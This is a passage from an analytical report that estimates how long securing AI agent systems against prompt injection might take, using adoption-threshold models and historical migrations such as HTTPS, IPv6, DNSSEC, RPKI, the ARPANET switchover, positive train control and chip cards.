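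The early record of these methods was mixed. SSH, a secure way to control a remote computer, largely replaced its insecure predecessors. Its commands worked much like the old ones, and an organisation got nearly all the benefit by switching its own machines. Organisations also used IPsec, which can encrypt any internet traffic, for remote access to their private networks, but this did not help it spread elsewhere. Card companies required online merchants to use HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, but the requirement covered too few sites to pass the threshold. In 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 of the necessary certificates, compared with 40 million .com domain names.

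Real companies also have different costs. Suppose that moving to the new design costs 4 for 200 companies, 6 for another 200, 8 for 300 and 20 for the last 300. The first 200 move at once, which raises the benefit of moving to 6.4, so the next 200 move too. That raises the benefit to 8.8, and the 300 companies with a cost of 8 follow. Adoption then stops at 70 percent, with the benefit at 12.4. The last 300 will not move voluntarily, because even universal adoption would give them a benefit of only 16, which is less than their cost of 20.

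Moving the 300 holdouts would still be worthwhile overall, because they would lose 4 each, or 1,200 in total, while the other 700 companies would gain 3.6 each, or 2,520. The winners could in principle compensate the losers, but Ozment and Schechter note that such gains are often spread over too many people for them to arrange the payments through a market. A government can compel the losers to move, but it must then cover their costs or expect resistance. Some holdouts are therefore making a sensible decision for themselves, and better information would not change their minds.

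Technologies that prove who sent a message have an additional problem. Suppose Bob's email program checks signatures and he receives an unsigned message that appears to come from Alice. It may be a forgery, or Alice may not have started signing her email. If Bob accepts unsigned messages, he loses the main benefit of the checks. If he rejects them, he loses contact with everyone who has not adopted signatures, which is worst for the earliest adopters. The provider of an email assistant faces the same choice when a calendar server has not been updated. Ozment and Schechter propose a secure way to look up who has adopted signatures, so that Bob can reject unsigned messages only when the supposed sender is known to sign. A trustworthy register of updated tool servers could do this for agents.

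### Lessons from earlier protocol changes

The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the technical direction of the internet, has published two studies of why some protocols spread and others don't. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008, RFC 5218) found that two factors matter most at the start. The protocol must meet a real need, ideally with benefits that exceed the costs for every organisation that has to change. It must also be incrementally deployable, meaning that early adopters gain something before the rest of the internet supports it.

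Network address translation, which lets many machines share one internet address, met both conditions because a single network could install it and benefit immediately. Multicast between networks, which sends one stream of data to many receivers, met neither. Every router between the sender and each receiver had to support it. Network operators would have had to upgrade their equipment and might have sold less bandwidth, while applications would have received most of the benefit.

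Good technical design had little effect on a protocol's initial success. Security flaws didn't hold protocols back either, because attackers often took an interest only once a protocol was widely used. This fits the history of MCP, which spread quickly while its specification still lacked critical security features. Thaler and Aboba warn that one cannot judge an average protocol a failure until five to ten years have passed.

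A replacement architecture has to spread and also displace the old one. In *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (RFC 8170), Thaler (2017) distinguishes a "flag day", when everyone switches at once, from a period of dual support. A flag day becomes impractical or impossible with many independent parties. During dual support, everyone has to maintain both designs, and the old one may continue to spread. Attackers also have twice as much to attack, and they can choose the weaker design or pretend not to understand the stronger one so that the other side falls back. An owner who has paid for the new architecture may therefore not get its full protection until the old one is switched off.

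Thaler recommends that planners first find out what people have installed, including variants that depart from the specification. The plan should set out what each party gains, the conditions for starting and ending each phase, how to measure progress, and a fallback if something breaks. Someone also needs to communicate the plan to people who do not follow technical standards. Competitors may hesitate to move separately, since a company whose service breaks during the change can lose customers to one that waited. A neutral organisation can help by persuading them to move at the same time.

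Bucknall and colleagues divide the obstacles to retrofitting security into practical and economic ones. Practical obstacles include the cost of the work, slower performance, service interruptions and the need to stay compatible with older systems. Economic obstacles remain even when the work is easy and cheap, because an owner may gain almost nothing until others act. People also judge the price of security against the insecure product they already have, so they may refuse to pay extra for a safer version they would have bought had it been the only one available.

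Describing exactly what each tool returns is a practical obstacle for the email assistant, and AI coding tools can probably help with it. If the assistant gains little until the calendar server's owner also updates, the obstacle is economic, and faster programming will not remove it. Compatibility is already a practical obstacle for MCP, whose specification keeps an older method of registering agent software as a fallback. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study that found flaws in how 96.6 percent of the tested servers handled that method.

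### Two formulas for the speed of a transition

A threshold shows whether a migration can start and where it may stop. To describe its speed, one needs a transition rate. If a constant share *h* of the systems still on the old design moves each month, the share left after *t* months is

(1 − *h*)^*t*.

If operators replace 5 percent of the remaining old systems each month, half of the original systems remain after about 13 and a half months, 10 percent after 45 months and 1 percent after 90. Cutting the share from 10 percent to 1 percent takes as long as cutting it from 100 percent to 10 percent.

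This calculation is accurate only if every remaining system is equally likely to move in the next month. Usually the quickest owners move first, so the average rate falls. Suppose 80 percent of systems have attentive owners, who move at 10 percent a month, and the other 20 percent have owners who move at 1 percent. The combined rate in the first month is 8.2 percent. If that rate continued, 5 percent of systems would remain after 35 months. Because the rate falls, reaching 5 percent would take 138 months, or eleven and a half years. Systems that nobody maintains have a rate of zero and may stay on the old design until someone turns them off.

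The formula also applies only to a fixed group of systems. If the number of agents doubles and all the new ones use the safer design, the share on the old design falls from 100 to 50 percent without any retrofits. Because the number of AI agents is growing so fast, the number of old systems matters as well as their share.

A constant rate leaves out network effects, under which each move makes the next more attractive. The logistic curve, an S-shaped curve, includes them in a simple way. If *x* is the share on the new design and *r* the growth rate, *x* increases at a rate of *r* · *x* · (1 − *x*). Growth is slow at first, fastest when half have moved, and slow again near the end. On this curve the ratio of moved to unmoved systems grows exponentially. It is 1 to 9 when 10 percent have moved and 9 to 1 when 90 percent have, an 81-fold increase. The time between the two points is therefore

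ln(81)/*r* ≈ 4.39/*r*.

With *r* at 0.1 per month, this takes 44 months.

Thaler's figures for Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN), a way for routers to signal that a connection is overloaded, show how unreliable early estimates of *r* can be. Among the million most popular web servers, support rose from near zero in 2008 to 11 percent in 2011, 30 percent in 2012 and 65 percent in late 2014. If the 2011 and 2012 figures are a year apart, they give an *r* of about 1.24 per year. At that rate, support would take three and a half years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, and would have reached about 90 percent by late 2014. The 2012 and 2014 figures imply that the same rise would take about seven and a half years.

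The curve also leaves out the wait before growth begins. Engineers standardised ECN in 2001, but early attempts to use it crashed some home routers, and adoption stalled until Linux and Windows servers began to support it by default. Even then, servers used ECN only if a client requested it, and clients did not request it by default.

The logistic curve is misleading about holdouts in much the same way as a constant rate. The standard curve assumes that everyone eventually moves, and that going from 90 to 99 percent takes only 2.4/*r*, about half as long as the rise from 10 to 90 percent. In the example with four levels of cost, adoption stopped at 70 percent, and someone who fitted a logistic curve to the early moves could easily have missed that limit. Neither formula can predict the effect of a legal deadline or a switch-off, which may cause owners who had ignored the change for years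 to move within a month.

### What the models predict for agents

Hosted products have the fewest economic obstacles because the provider can make most of the change alone. The provider still has to believe that the added safety is worth losing some of the tasks its assistant can complete. If customers would leave for a less restrictive rival, providers may wait until their competitors switch too. Companies that build their own agents face higher switching costs, and their decisions will depend more on whether they are liable for the harm their agents do.

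Among the replacement designs, checking layers should spread first because, like SSH, they are useful even to the first owner who installs one. Separate channels for instructions and data between agents are of little use until the receiving agents accept them. Early success with checking layers could also delay the move to separate channels. Thaler reports that workarounds for the shortage of internet addresses reduced the incentive to adopt IPv6, the protocol meant to end the shortage.

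Independent tool servers are the most likely to get stuck below the adoption threshold, because the benefit of updating a server depends on clients also updating, and vice versa. Self-hosted agents can often benefit from a retrofit even if nothing else is updated, but some of their owners have stopped paying attention to them. The models therefore predict that replacement will have a long tail in both groups.

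Progress in AI can both lower and raise the threshold. In the example with identical companies, if coding tools reduce the moving cost from 10 to 7, the threshold falls from 50 to 25 percent. If models also become better at resisting prompt injection, so that a company moving alone gains only 1 instead of 4, the threshold returns to 50 percent. A wave of damaging attacks would increase the benefit again. Ozment and Schechter made a similar point about the internet's domain name system, whose owners had little reason to secure it while attackers had easier targets.

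Bucknall and colleagues conclude that agents should be at least as hard to secure as internet protocols were. Their argument that agents face similar economic obstacles is persuasive where many independent owners share a protocol, but weaker as a basis for a general minimum. They acknowledge that developers update models frequently, which could improve security without a change to the protocol, and that MCP's concentrated leadership might be able to impose security from the top. Hosted products can also avoid most of the coordination that slowed the internet's upgrades. In favor of their conclusion, many agent vulnerabilities still lack a robust solution, whereas internet engineers had working ones to install.

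None of these models can predict how long the retrofit will take. The costs and benefits in the threshold example are invented. Even with exact values, the model would show only where adoption starts and stops, because Ozment and Schechter assume that owners who decide to adopt can do so instantly. Thaler calls timelines for such transitions "notoriously difficult to predict".

DNSSEC adds signatures to the internet's address book. In 2006, Ozment and Schechter expected government requirements, subsidised software and bundled features to bring about its wide adoption among those who would benefit from it, but they did not say how soon. Twenty years later, Bucknall and colleagues put its adoption below 10%.

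## Internet upgrades without a common deadline

Four upgrades to the internet show how long a replacement can take when many owners each decide for themselves whether to install it. HTTPS encrypts web traffic, IPv6 supplies new addresses, DNSSEC signs the records in the internet's address book, and RPKI signs the data that networks use to route traffic. None had a common deadline. RPKI passed 50 percent adoption about 12 years after engineers standardised it, HTTPS after about 16 years, and IPv6 after 28. DNSSEC has not reached 10 percent after 21 years.

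### HTTPS before free certificates

HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, originally sent everything unencrypted. Anyone who controlled part of the route, such as the operator of a café's wifi, could read a password or insert malicious code into a page. Netscape, an early browser maker, introduced an encrypted version in the mid-1990s, and internet engineers published HTTPS as a standard in 2000. Browsers and server software supported it, so it got through the standard and implementation stages early, but it stalled before default use. Mirian, Thompson and colleagues (2018) argue in *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* that this happened because encryption was optional and each website's owner had to turn it on.

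The owner first needed a certificate, a signed file that assures browsers that a server belongs to the domain name in the address bar. To get one, the owner had to create a key with obscure commands, prove control of the domain, pay a certificate authority (an organisation that browsers trust to issue these files), install the certificate, and repeat the process about a year later. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that the average price among the five largest authorities in 2015 was $178 a year. Installation often took an administrator more than an hour, and about a fifth of certificates expired before their owners renewed them.

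Images and scripts on an encrypted page also had to come over encrypted connections, or the browser might block them. A newspaper that was ready to switch to encryption could therefore have to wait for its advertising suppliers to support it. Site owners who didn't switch faced little harm themselves, because visitors bore most of the risk of interception.

*Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that 44 of 100 leading websites sent visitors to the encrypted version by default in February 2017, up from 24 a year earlier. Among the million most popular sites, the share was 10 percent, up from 5 percent ten months earlier. So about 26 percent of the leading sites that had not yet switched did so within a year, compared with about 6 percent a year among the top million. The second rate is rough because sites enter and leave that list.

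Users were better protected than these counts suggest, because a few sites account for most browsing. Most page loads in desktop browsers were already encrypted by February 2017. *You, the Web and Your Device* (2018) found that 20 domains supplied around 85 percent of the encrypted traffic it measured in 2016. *A Long Way to the Top* (2018) reports that in tests from May 2018, 75 percent of a list of popular sites accepted an encrypted connection, but only 37 percent of .com, .net and .org domains did. Similarly, a few large agent providers could protect most users' sessions while most tool servers stayed as they were.

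### Free certificates, browser warnings and mandates

Web encryption spread quickly after 15 slow years. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that encrypted connections rose from 30–45 percent of page loads in Chrome in 2015 to 95–99 percent around 2020, depending on the operating system. The unencrypted share therefore shrank by an average of 38 to 57 percent a year. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the change to free certificates, browser warnings and a US government mandate.

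Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates are free, and software on the owner's server can request, install and renew them automatically. They expire after 90 days, partly to encourage owners to automate. Many owners didn't even have to do the initial setup, because around 200 hosting companies built the service into their products. About half of the domains with a Let's Encrypt certificate got it through a plugin for a single hosting control panel. By January 2019 the authority had issued certificates for 223 million domain names.

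The best evidence that automation mattered comes from comparing hosts. Mirian and colleagues examined sites ranked below the top 10,000 in August 2017. At Cloudflare, which turned encryption on automatically at no charge, 80.6 percent of these sites supported HTTPS. The share was 23.8 percent at GoDaddy, which left encryption out of its basic plan and charged for it on others, and 25.4 percent among sites that ran their own servers. A site's age and server software predicted very little. Some of the gap may reflect the customers, since owners who care about security may have chosen hosts that offered HTTPS. Still, small owners tend to keep the settings they are given, and *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (2016) found that only 54 percent of domains were using the free certificates they had obtained.

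Let's Encrypt can't explain most of the rise in encrypted page loads. In early 2019 its certificates secured only 3.6 percent of new encrypted connections in a test version of Firefox, because the busiest sites bought certificates elsewhere. Of the long-established popular sites that had adopted Let's Encrypt, 75 percent had previously used HTTPS with another authority. Aas and colleagues, many of whom founded the service, conclude that it caused significant growth in HTTPS. Their data support this for the number of websites, especially small ones, but much less for the volume of traffic. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016) likewise found that the service was reaching the cheaper end of the hosting market in its first year.

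Browser warnings gave site owners a different incentive, the fear of losing visitors. In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began warning people who entered passwords or card numbers on unencrypted pages, and Chrome later labelled all such pages "Not secure". Browser makers also reserved some new features for encrypted sites, and Google's search engine ranked those sites slightly higher. But the share of leading sites that used encryption by default nearly doubled in the year to February 2017, before the warnings had much time to take effect. Felt and colleagues attribute that growth to public demand and the new features, although some owners may have acted on advance notice of the warnings. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues acknowledge in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (2026) that users can overlook a passive label.

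The US government required its federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. This gave suppliers a large customer that needed encryption, but the rule applied to a tiny part of the web. The earlier card-industry rule had secured payment pages for years without leading the rest of the web to adopt encryption. Nobody has isolated the wider effect of the federal mandate or of the warnings. Doing so is harder because the 2013 disclosures of mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency prompted many technology companies to encrypt their traffic in the same period.

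Progress largely stopped around 2020. The largest group still unencrypted is private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router or a company's internal site. Many networks use the same private addresses, so no authority can verify a single owner and issue an ordinary certificate. Excluding these addresses raises the encrypted share on Linux from 84 to nearly 97 percent, and on Android and Mac to over 99 percent. Other unencrypted sites were easy to convert. Some used an unencrypted connection only to redirect visitors to an encrypted one, and their owners had not paid attention to it.

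In October 2026 Chrome began to ask all users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site. Google could do this without much disruption because few such sites were left. In a trial a year earlier, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. Users can still click through the warning, so the old design has not been completely switched off 26 years after the standard. But browser makers can now set deadlines. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) gives site owners until 15 March 2027 to replace certificates that depend on one older type of key.

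### IPv6 and the cost of running two systems

Every network on the internet needs addresses, and the original system, IPv4, has only a few billion. IPv6, standardised in 1998, has vastly more. The IPv4 shortage is the same kind of flaw as those in agents, though it is not a security hole, because no repair to a single network can create more addresses.

Ford (2026), in *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*, reports that the share of Google's users connecting over IPv6 first passed half on 28 March 2026, at 50.1 percent. Other measures are lower. *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), from APNIC, which distributes internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, puts worldwide IPv6 capability at 42 percent after weighting countries by their number of internet users. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, points out that IPv6 carries only about 10 percent of traffic at a large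 Seattle exchange where networks connect to one another.

The main obstacle to replacing IPv4 with IPv6 is that the two cannot communicate directly. An internet provider that moves to IPv6 must still run IPv4 or pay for translation equipment, because its customers need to reach websites that have only IPv4 addresses. A website that adds IPv6 gains few visitors, because nearly everyone who can use IPv6 can already reach the site over IPv4. Early adopters therefore pay for both systems until almost everyone else has moved. Letting many devices share one address has also kept IPv4 usable.

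Established providers had also invested heavily in IPv4 and wanted to earn that money back, while newer companies had less invested in it. Reliance Jio, an Indian mobile operator, used IPv6 on a large scale as it built its network, and India has now reached 72 percent IPv6 adoption. Spain is at 10 percent and Egypt at 4. Some of the worldwide growth therefore comes from new networks that needed no retrofit.

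Growth has not followed the S-shaped curve of the standard model either. In a comment under APNIC's article, a reader fits a straight line to the figures since 2018, with a rise of 10 percentage points every three years. If that continued, Google's measure would reach 90 percent around 2038, and many of the users it counts would still need IPv4 to reach sites without IPv6.

### DNSSEC and the lone adopter

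The Domain Name System originally had no way to prove that an answer was genuine, so an attacker who forged one could send users to a fake site. DNSSEC, introduced in 2005, lets the owner of a domain sign its records. According to Verisign, the operators of the system's root signed it in 2010. All other signatures derive their authority from the root.

A signature protects a user only if someone checks it, usually a resolver, which is a server that looks up names for users. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) reports that in 2025, signatures were checked for 36 percent of users, and 7 percent of domains were signed. According to CircleID, the first figure largely reflects which resolver an internet provider has chosen, and the second reflects whether domain owners have signed their domains. If the two were unrelated, a random user visiting a random domain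 would be protected only about 2.5 percent of the time.

Other counts are also low. Whisper Security found signatures on 4.7 percent of 209 million domains with general endings such as .com, and on 12.6 percent of the most popular sites in that group. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) reports that in September, 10.36 percent of queries to Cloudflare's public resolver concerned signed domains, but only 0.54 percent were validated end to end.

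A single domain owner has little reason to sign. Most visitors' resolvers won't check the signature, and a setup mistake can make the domain unreachable for visitors whose resolvers do. HTTPS already gives some protection against a fake site, because the impostor would normally lack a valid certificate. Setting up DNSSEC has also been a manual job that often involves several companies, much like buying a certificate before Let's Encrypt.

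Registry entries can now be updated automatically. The domain owner's technical provider publishes a signed request in the domain's own records, and the registry above it reads the request and updates its entry. Registries for several country domains, including those of Switzerland, Sweden and the Czech Republic, already do this. But the registry for .com, which accounts for 42 percent of the world's domains, cannot do so without approval from ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names. Meanwhile, the number of these entries is growing slowly. Osterweil (2026), in *DNSSEC and Security Workshop*, counted about 795,000 more in February 2026 than in the previous October, equivalent to roughly 0.2 percent of all domains.

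### RPKI and the influence of large networks

Networks find routes by telling their neighbours which addresses they can reach. The protocol for these announcements has no built-in way to verify them (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, *ru-RPKI-ready*, 2025). A network can therefore attract traffic meant for another, through error or malice. RPKI lets the holder of a block of addresses publish a signed record of which network may announce it, and other networks can then reject announcements that conflict with the record. *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (2025) dates RPKI's design to 2012.

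Signed records came to cover more than half of IPv4 routes in 2024 (NANOG, *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*). Coverage was 61.7 percent on 1 April 2026 (Gorman, *Routing Security Update*, 2026) and had been growing by about six percentage points a year (APNIC, *Routing security in APAC*, 2026).

Rejecting bad routes is less common than signing good ones. A presentation by APNIC (2026) puts the rejection rate at 26.6 percent worldwide and 13.2 percent in the Asia-Pacific region. Signing a record still brings an immediate benefit, because the largest backbone networks, on which much of the world's traffic depends, reject routes that conflict with signed records. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* finds that these conflicting routes rarely spread to more than a third of the internet. A domain owner who adopts DNSSEC has no equally powerful group of networks to enforce the signature.

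Kentik also documents the fastest change in any of these four upgrades, in China, where the share of routes with signed records rose from 4 to 81 percent between April and July 2026. The national registry had published records for the country's main internet providers, and one record grew from 69 authorisations to 19,975. South Korea's share remained near zero, although its networks are highly advanced. Publishing these records also carries some risk, since a mistake in North Korea's records caused a national outage.

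### How well the four cases fit AI agents

The upgrades in the table below are measured in different units, which affects the last column. For example, HTTPS reached half of page loads before it reached half of all websites.

| Upgrade | Standard | Along the way | Latest share | Time from standard to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 2000 | 30–45% of page loads in Chrome (2015) | About 97% to over 99% of page loads on public sites (2025) | About 16 years |
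| IPv6 | 1998 | 49.6% of Google's users (June 2025) | 50.1% of Google's users (March 2026) | 28 years |
| DNSSEC | 2005 | Root signed (2010) | 7% of domains (2025) | Not reached after 21 years |
| RPKI | 2012 | More than 50% of IPv4 routes (2024) | 61.7% of IPv4 routes (April 2026) | About 12 years |

Independent tool servers resemble these cases most closely because they also have many owners who depend on one another's updates. If a replacement for MCP could not talk to existing servers, everyone would have to run both protocols, as with IPv6. Separate channels for instructions and data would face the same problem as DNSSEC. A checking layer around a single agent would avoid both problems.

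The history of HTTPS also suggests ways to speed up adoption. Bucknall and colleagues propose free, automated scanning and certification of MCP servers, warnings in the official software libraries when an agent connects to an uncertified server, and requirements from governments or large companies. The hosting evidence suggests that if a few companies come to host most tool servers, persuading them to change their defaults should achieve more than appealing to each server's owner.

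MCP's leadership is also more centralised than that of the internet's protocols. Two lead maintainers have final say over its direction, and six core maintainers make the technical decisions. The maintainers added an optional method of authorisation in March 2025 and had revised it by November, which is very fast compared with DNSSEC. But they cannot update other people's servers, whereas China's registry could publish the records itself.

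The transition could be faster for AI agents than it was for the web because the software is newer. The web had been growing on unencrypted connections for two decades before certificates became free and automatic, while MCP is two years old and agent developers update their models every few months. If MCP's maintainers made a secure design the default soon, many future servers would never need a retrofit, but the number that do will grow with each year of delay.

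The most serious mismatch is that website owners in 2000 could install working encryption that took nothing away from their sites, whereas the replacement designs for agents still involve trade-offs and have no finished standard. The 12 to 28 years in the table start from a finished standard, so any time spent finishing one for agents would be additional.

These durations are therefore a reasonable guide for independently run tool servers, but a poor one for hosted products, which need far less coordination. For business agents, the five years in which most web traffic became encrypted are probably more relevant than the 15 years before them, if software suppliers make the new design free, automatic and at least as useful as the old one.

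## Migrations forced by a date, a law or liability

Deadlines have produced both the fastest and the most complete migrations of shared infrastructure. The ARPANET moved to a new protocol within about two years of the formal warning to users. US railroads installed automatic braking on every mile of track the law covered, but finished five years late. In both cases the rule applied to systems already in use, and somebody could penalise or disconnect owners who ignored it. Most of the dates governments have set for post-quantum encryption are only advisory, and adoption so far bears little relation to them.

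### The ARPANET changeover of 1983

In 1981 the ARPANET linked about 200 computers through a protocol called NCP. Its replacement, TCP/IP, had been in development for eight years. Vint Cerf, one of TCP/IP's designers, spent almost five years before the changeover pushing for versions that ran on as many operating systems as possible (quoted in Russell 2009, *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*). DARPA, the defence research agency that funded the network, did not want every site to write its own software. In 1981 it awarded seven contracts to write TCP/IP code for the main types of computer, according to History of Computer Communications' *TCP/IP and XNS 1981*.

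Jon Postel, who edited the network's technical documents, warned users in October 1981 that they had fourteen and a half months left to switch to TCP/IP. His *NCP/TCP Transition Plan* (Postel, 1981) set out the steps the following month. Every site had to start work by January 1982, and any new host was to support only TCP/IP, so that the number of NCP hosts would stop growing. The last host was to finish converting that November. Until then, a few relay hosts that ran both protocols would pass mail, files and remote logins between old hosts and new ones.

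Postel estimated the load on the relays by multiplying the number of hosts that had only NCP by the number that had only TCP/IP. An even split of the 200 hosts would have given 100 × 100, or 10,000. But he expected most hosts to run both protocols for a while, which would let them communicate without a relay. On his projected numbers, the load would peak in September 1982 at 85 × 45, or 3,825. Running both protocols made the change easier, and this period had a fixed end, which the move to IPv6 has never had.

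In March 1982 the US Defense Department declared TCP/IP its official standard (Internet Society, 2016). ARPANET's managers then rehearsed switching off the older protocol, NCP. They blocked it for a whole day in the middle of the year and held longer tests in the autumn. Notices from Carnegie Mellon University, preserved in self-issued.info's *Arpanet Protocol Thread*, announced a four-hour test on 1 October and a 48-hour test on 13 December.

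Nine days before the deadline, the university was far from ready. Its Unix machines worked, but a second type of computer needed another machine to translate for it, a third still needed software that its maker had released only on 15 December, and nobody could say when a fourth would be ready. The university had reasonably stable connections to only five other sites.

Much of the migration happened after the deadline. *Summary of Smallberg Surveys* (Westine, Smallberg and Postel, 1983) reports that 95 of 314 hosts accepted a remote login over TCP/IP on 28 December 1982, 151 of 315 on 4 January 1983 and 190 of 325 on 22 February. Excluding about 37 hosts that were never going to offer such services, roughly 31 percent of those that had not yet moved did so in the week around New Year, and a similar share of the rest did so over the next seven weeks. Some of the hosts that moved around New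 Year may have had the software ready and only switched it on.

The managers enforced the deadline with a filter in the network's switches. Postel had pointed out in November 1981 that a simple change would let the switches discard all NCP traffic. Malis (2020), in *Question*, describes writing the filter to work host by host. He spent New Year's Day turning off NCP for every host without an exemption from DARPA, and took calls from unhappy site managers. In an earlier message, signed Andy (2006), he recalled that the list of exemptions grew for a few days and then quickly shrank. He believed NCP would have lasted much longer without enforcement.

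A few sites were offline for up to three months while they converted, according to Living Internet's *TCP/IP Internet Protocol*. Participants remember the end of the conversion differently. Alex McKenzie, another ARPANET veteran, wrote that it was complete by June 1983, while Malis recalled that very few NCP-only hosts were left by the end of that year.

Official backing did much less for OSI, a set of protocols that international standards bodies developed in the 1980s as a rival to TCP/IP. Bucknall and colleagues recount that the European Community, national telephone administrations and large computer makers all endorsed it. But its specifications were so complex that makers struggled to build products that worked together, while TCP/IP already had users and working software. By the early 1990s many OSI committees were coordinating by email over TCP/IP, and the US and European mandates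 for OSI faded.

### Positive Train Control

Positive Train Control (PTC) is the closest physical counterpart to retrofitting AI agents, because it adds an automatic check on an operator who keeps doing the work. In September 2008, a commuter train in Los Angeles whose engineer had been texting ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The National Transportation Safety Board had recommended such technology since 1969. A month after the collision, Congress gave railroads until 31 December 2015 to install PTC on main lines that carried passengers or certain toxic chemicals.

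*Positive Train Control* (2015), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes more than 20 major components that work together to stop a train. They are on the locomotive, beside the track and in the dispatch office.

1. Devices beside the track report signals and the positions of switches by radio.
2. The dispatch office sends speed limits, work zones and the limits of the stretch on which the train may move.
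3. A computer on the locomotive compares this information with the train's speed, its satellite position and a database of the track.
4. If the train is about to break a limit, the computer warns the engineer.
5. If the engineer does not respond in time, the computer applies the brakes.

The computer has to act early because trains need a long distance to stop. A train travelling at speed *v* and slowing at a constant rate *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). At 22 metres per second (about 50 miles per hour), a freight train that slows by 0.15 metres per second every second needs about 1.6 kilometres. The system does not prevent collisions at road crossings or the deaths of trespassers, who account for most rail-related deaths in the US.

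Positive train control (PTC) resembles the checking layer that Tran and colleagues propose for agents, since in both a separate system can overrule the operator without replacing it. GAO found in 2013 that almost all railroads were adding PTC to their existing infrastructure. Even this less disruptive retrofit took twelve years.

The Federal Railroad Administration needed the first fifteen months to write the rules. Its *Status of Positive Train Control Implementation* (2015) says that the technical requirements did not fundamentally change after January 2010. The agency kept revising which lines the rules covered until 2014, partly because the railroads' trade association sued. These revisions cut the required track from about 70,000 miles to 60,000.

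Railroads then had to find radio frequencies, but in many places other companies already held the licences. Some of these companies were using the frequencies and would not sell, others asked for terms that the railroads considered unfair, and courts were still deciding who owned a few licences. Different PTC systems also used different radios in similar frequency bands, and a strong signal from one could prevent another from receiving a weak one.

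Suppliers were another bottleneck. Four main companies had proven they could deliver the technology, and smaller railroads had trouble getting parts and support from them. Much of the equipment was also the first of its kind. Some components had existed before the law, but nobody had designed or tested them to work with so many others.

Railroads often run trains on each other's track, so their positive train control (PTC) systems had to work together, which added to the work. A locomotive has to obey the PTC system of whichever railroad's track it is on, without interruption as it crosses from one to another. One large freight railroad had 260 tenants (companies that use its track) and had to work out with each whether the tenant's locomotives needed the equipment. A railroad could finish its own track on time and still be unable to run PTC fully because its tenants were late.

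By the summer of 2015, most railroads could not meet the deadline. PBS NewsHour reported that Union Pacific, the largest freight railroad, had equipped none of its 6,532 locomotives. Only three of 38 railroads had filed the safety plan required before they could operate positive train control (PTC). Of the 29 railroads that GAO interviewed, 20 expected to finish one to five years late. In May, a speeding passenger train derailed in Philadelphia on track where PTC was not yet working, killing eight people.

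Regulators could have started fining railroads in January 2016, with penalties such as $25,000 for wilfully failing to finish a section of track. But several railroads warned that they would stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals if the deadline wasn't extended. In October 2015 Congress moved it to the end of 2018 and gave railroads up to two more years if they had installed the equipment and met other conditions. As the new deadline approached, more than half of the commuter railroads were at risk of missing it or failing to qualify for the extra time, according to RT&S's *More than half of commuter railroads at risk of missing PTC deadline*.

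This migration was unusually complete. At the end of September 2020, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) listed about 223 miles of required track, or 0.4 percent, still without active positive train control (PTC). Three months later, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was working on all 57,536 miles. The government had provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans. Unlike the internet upgrades, this migration had no lingering holdouts, largely because every mile belonged to one of 41 known railroads and the regulator published their progress every quarter.

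### Chip cards and the liability shift

Liability can push companies to upgrade even when no law requires it. The magnetic stripe on an older payment card holds fixed data, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip computes a new code for each payment, so a copied code won't work for the next one. Chip cards were common in Europe by the mid-2000s, but American banks and shops had little reason to go first. Chips gave banks no protection at terminals that read only stripes, and shops had little reason to replace their terminals because the bank that issued a card usually paid for counterfeits.

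In August 2011 Visa announced that liability for counterfeit card fraud would change on 1 October 2015, and the other large card networks adopted the same date. From then on, if a criminal used a counterfeit copy of a chip card in a terminal that could not read chips, the shop's side of the transaction bore the loss. A shop that bought a chip terminal avoided this liability whatever other shops did. The change worked like the liability in the threshold example.

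Visa counted about 392,000 US shops and other locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015. By mid-2019 it counted 3.7 million, or about 80 percent of storefronts. In shops that had upgraded, counterfeit fraud had fallen by 87 percent. Retailers objected to the cost, which their trade federation put at around $30 billion. The remaining fifth of storefronts could keep their old terminals if they accepted the risk, which may have been reasonable for a shop that sells cheap goods to regular customers.

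Fuel stations originally had until October 2017, because their card readers are built into the pumps. In December 2016 the card networks postponed this date to October 2020. Some older pumps had to be replaced, which could mean breaking up concrete, and approved parts and software were scarce. During the pandemic the networks postponed the date again, to April 2021. Mastercard plans to stop issuing cards with magnetic stripes in 2029 and to have none in circulation by 2033, 22 years after Visa's announcement.

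| | ARPANET | Train control | Chip cards in shops | Chip cards at fuel pumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | October 1981 | October 2008 | August 2011 | August 2011 |
| First deadline | January 1983 | December 2015 | October 2015 | October 2017 |
| Extensions | Temporary, for single hosts | To 2018, then up to 2020 | None | To 2020, then April 2021 |
| Result | Complete or nearly so during 1983 | Complete in December 2020 | About 80% of storefronts by mid-2019 | Liability shifted in April 2021 |
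| Cost | Seven DARPA contracts and each site's own work | $3.4 billion in federal grants and loans, plus the railroads' own money | About $30 billion, by the retailers' estimate | New readers, and new pumps at some stations |
| Holdouts | A few sites offline for up to three months | None on the required track | About 20% of storefronts in mid-2019 | Stations that accepted the liability |

Only the two migrations that needed new physical equipment in awkward places, along railway lines and inside fuel pumps, had their deadlines postponed. Fuel stations had the same announcement and the same kind of penalty as shops, so the equipment itself probably caused much of their delay. Retrofitting AI agents doesn't involve construction work, so it should avoid this part of the delay, but it also depends on suppliers and on other companies' systems.

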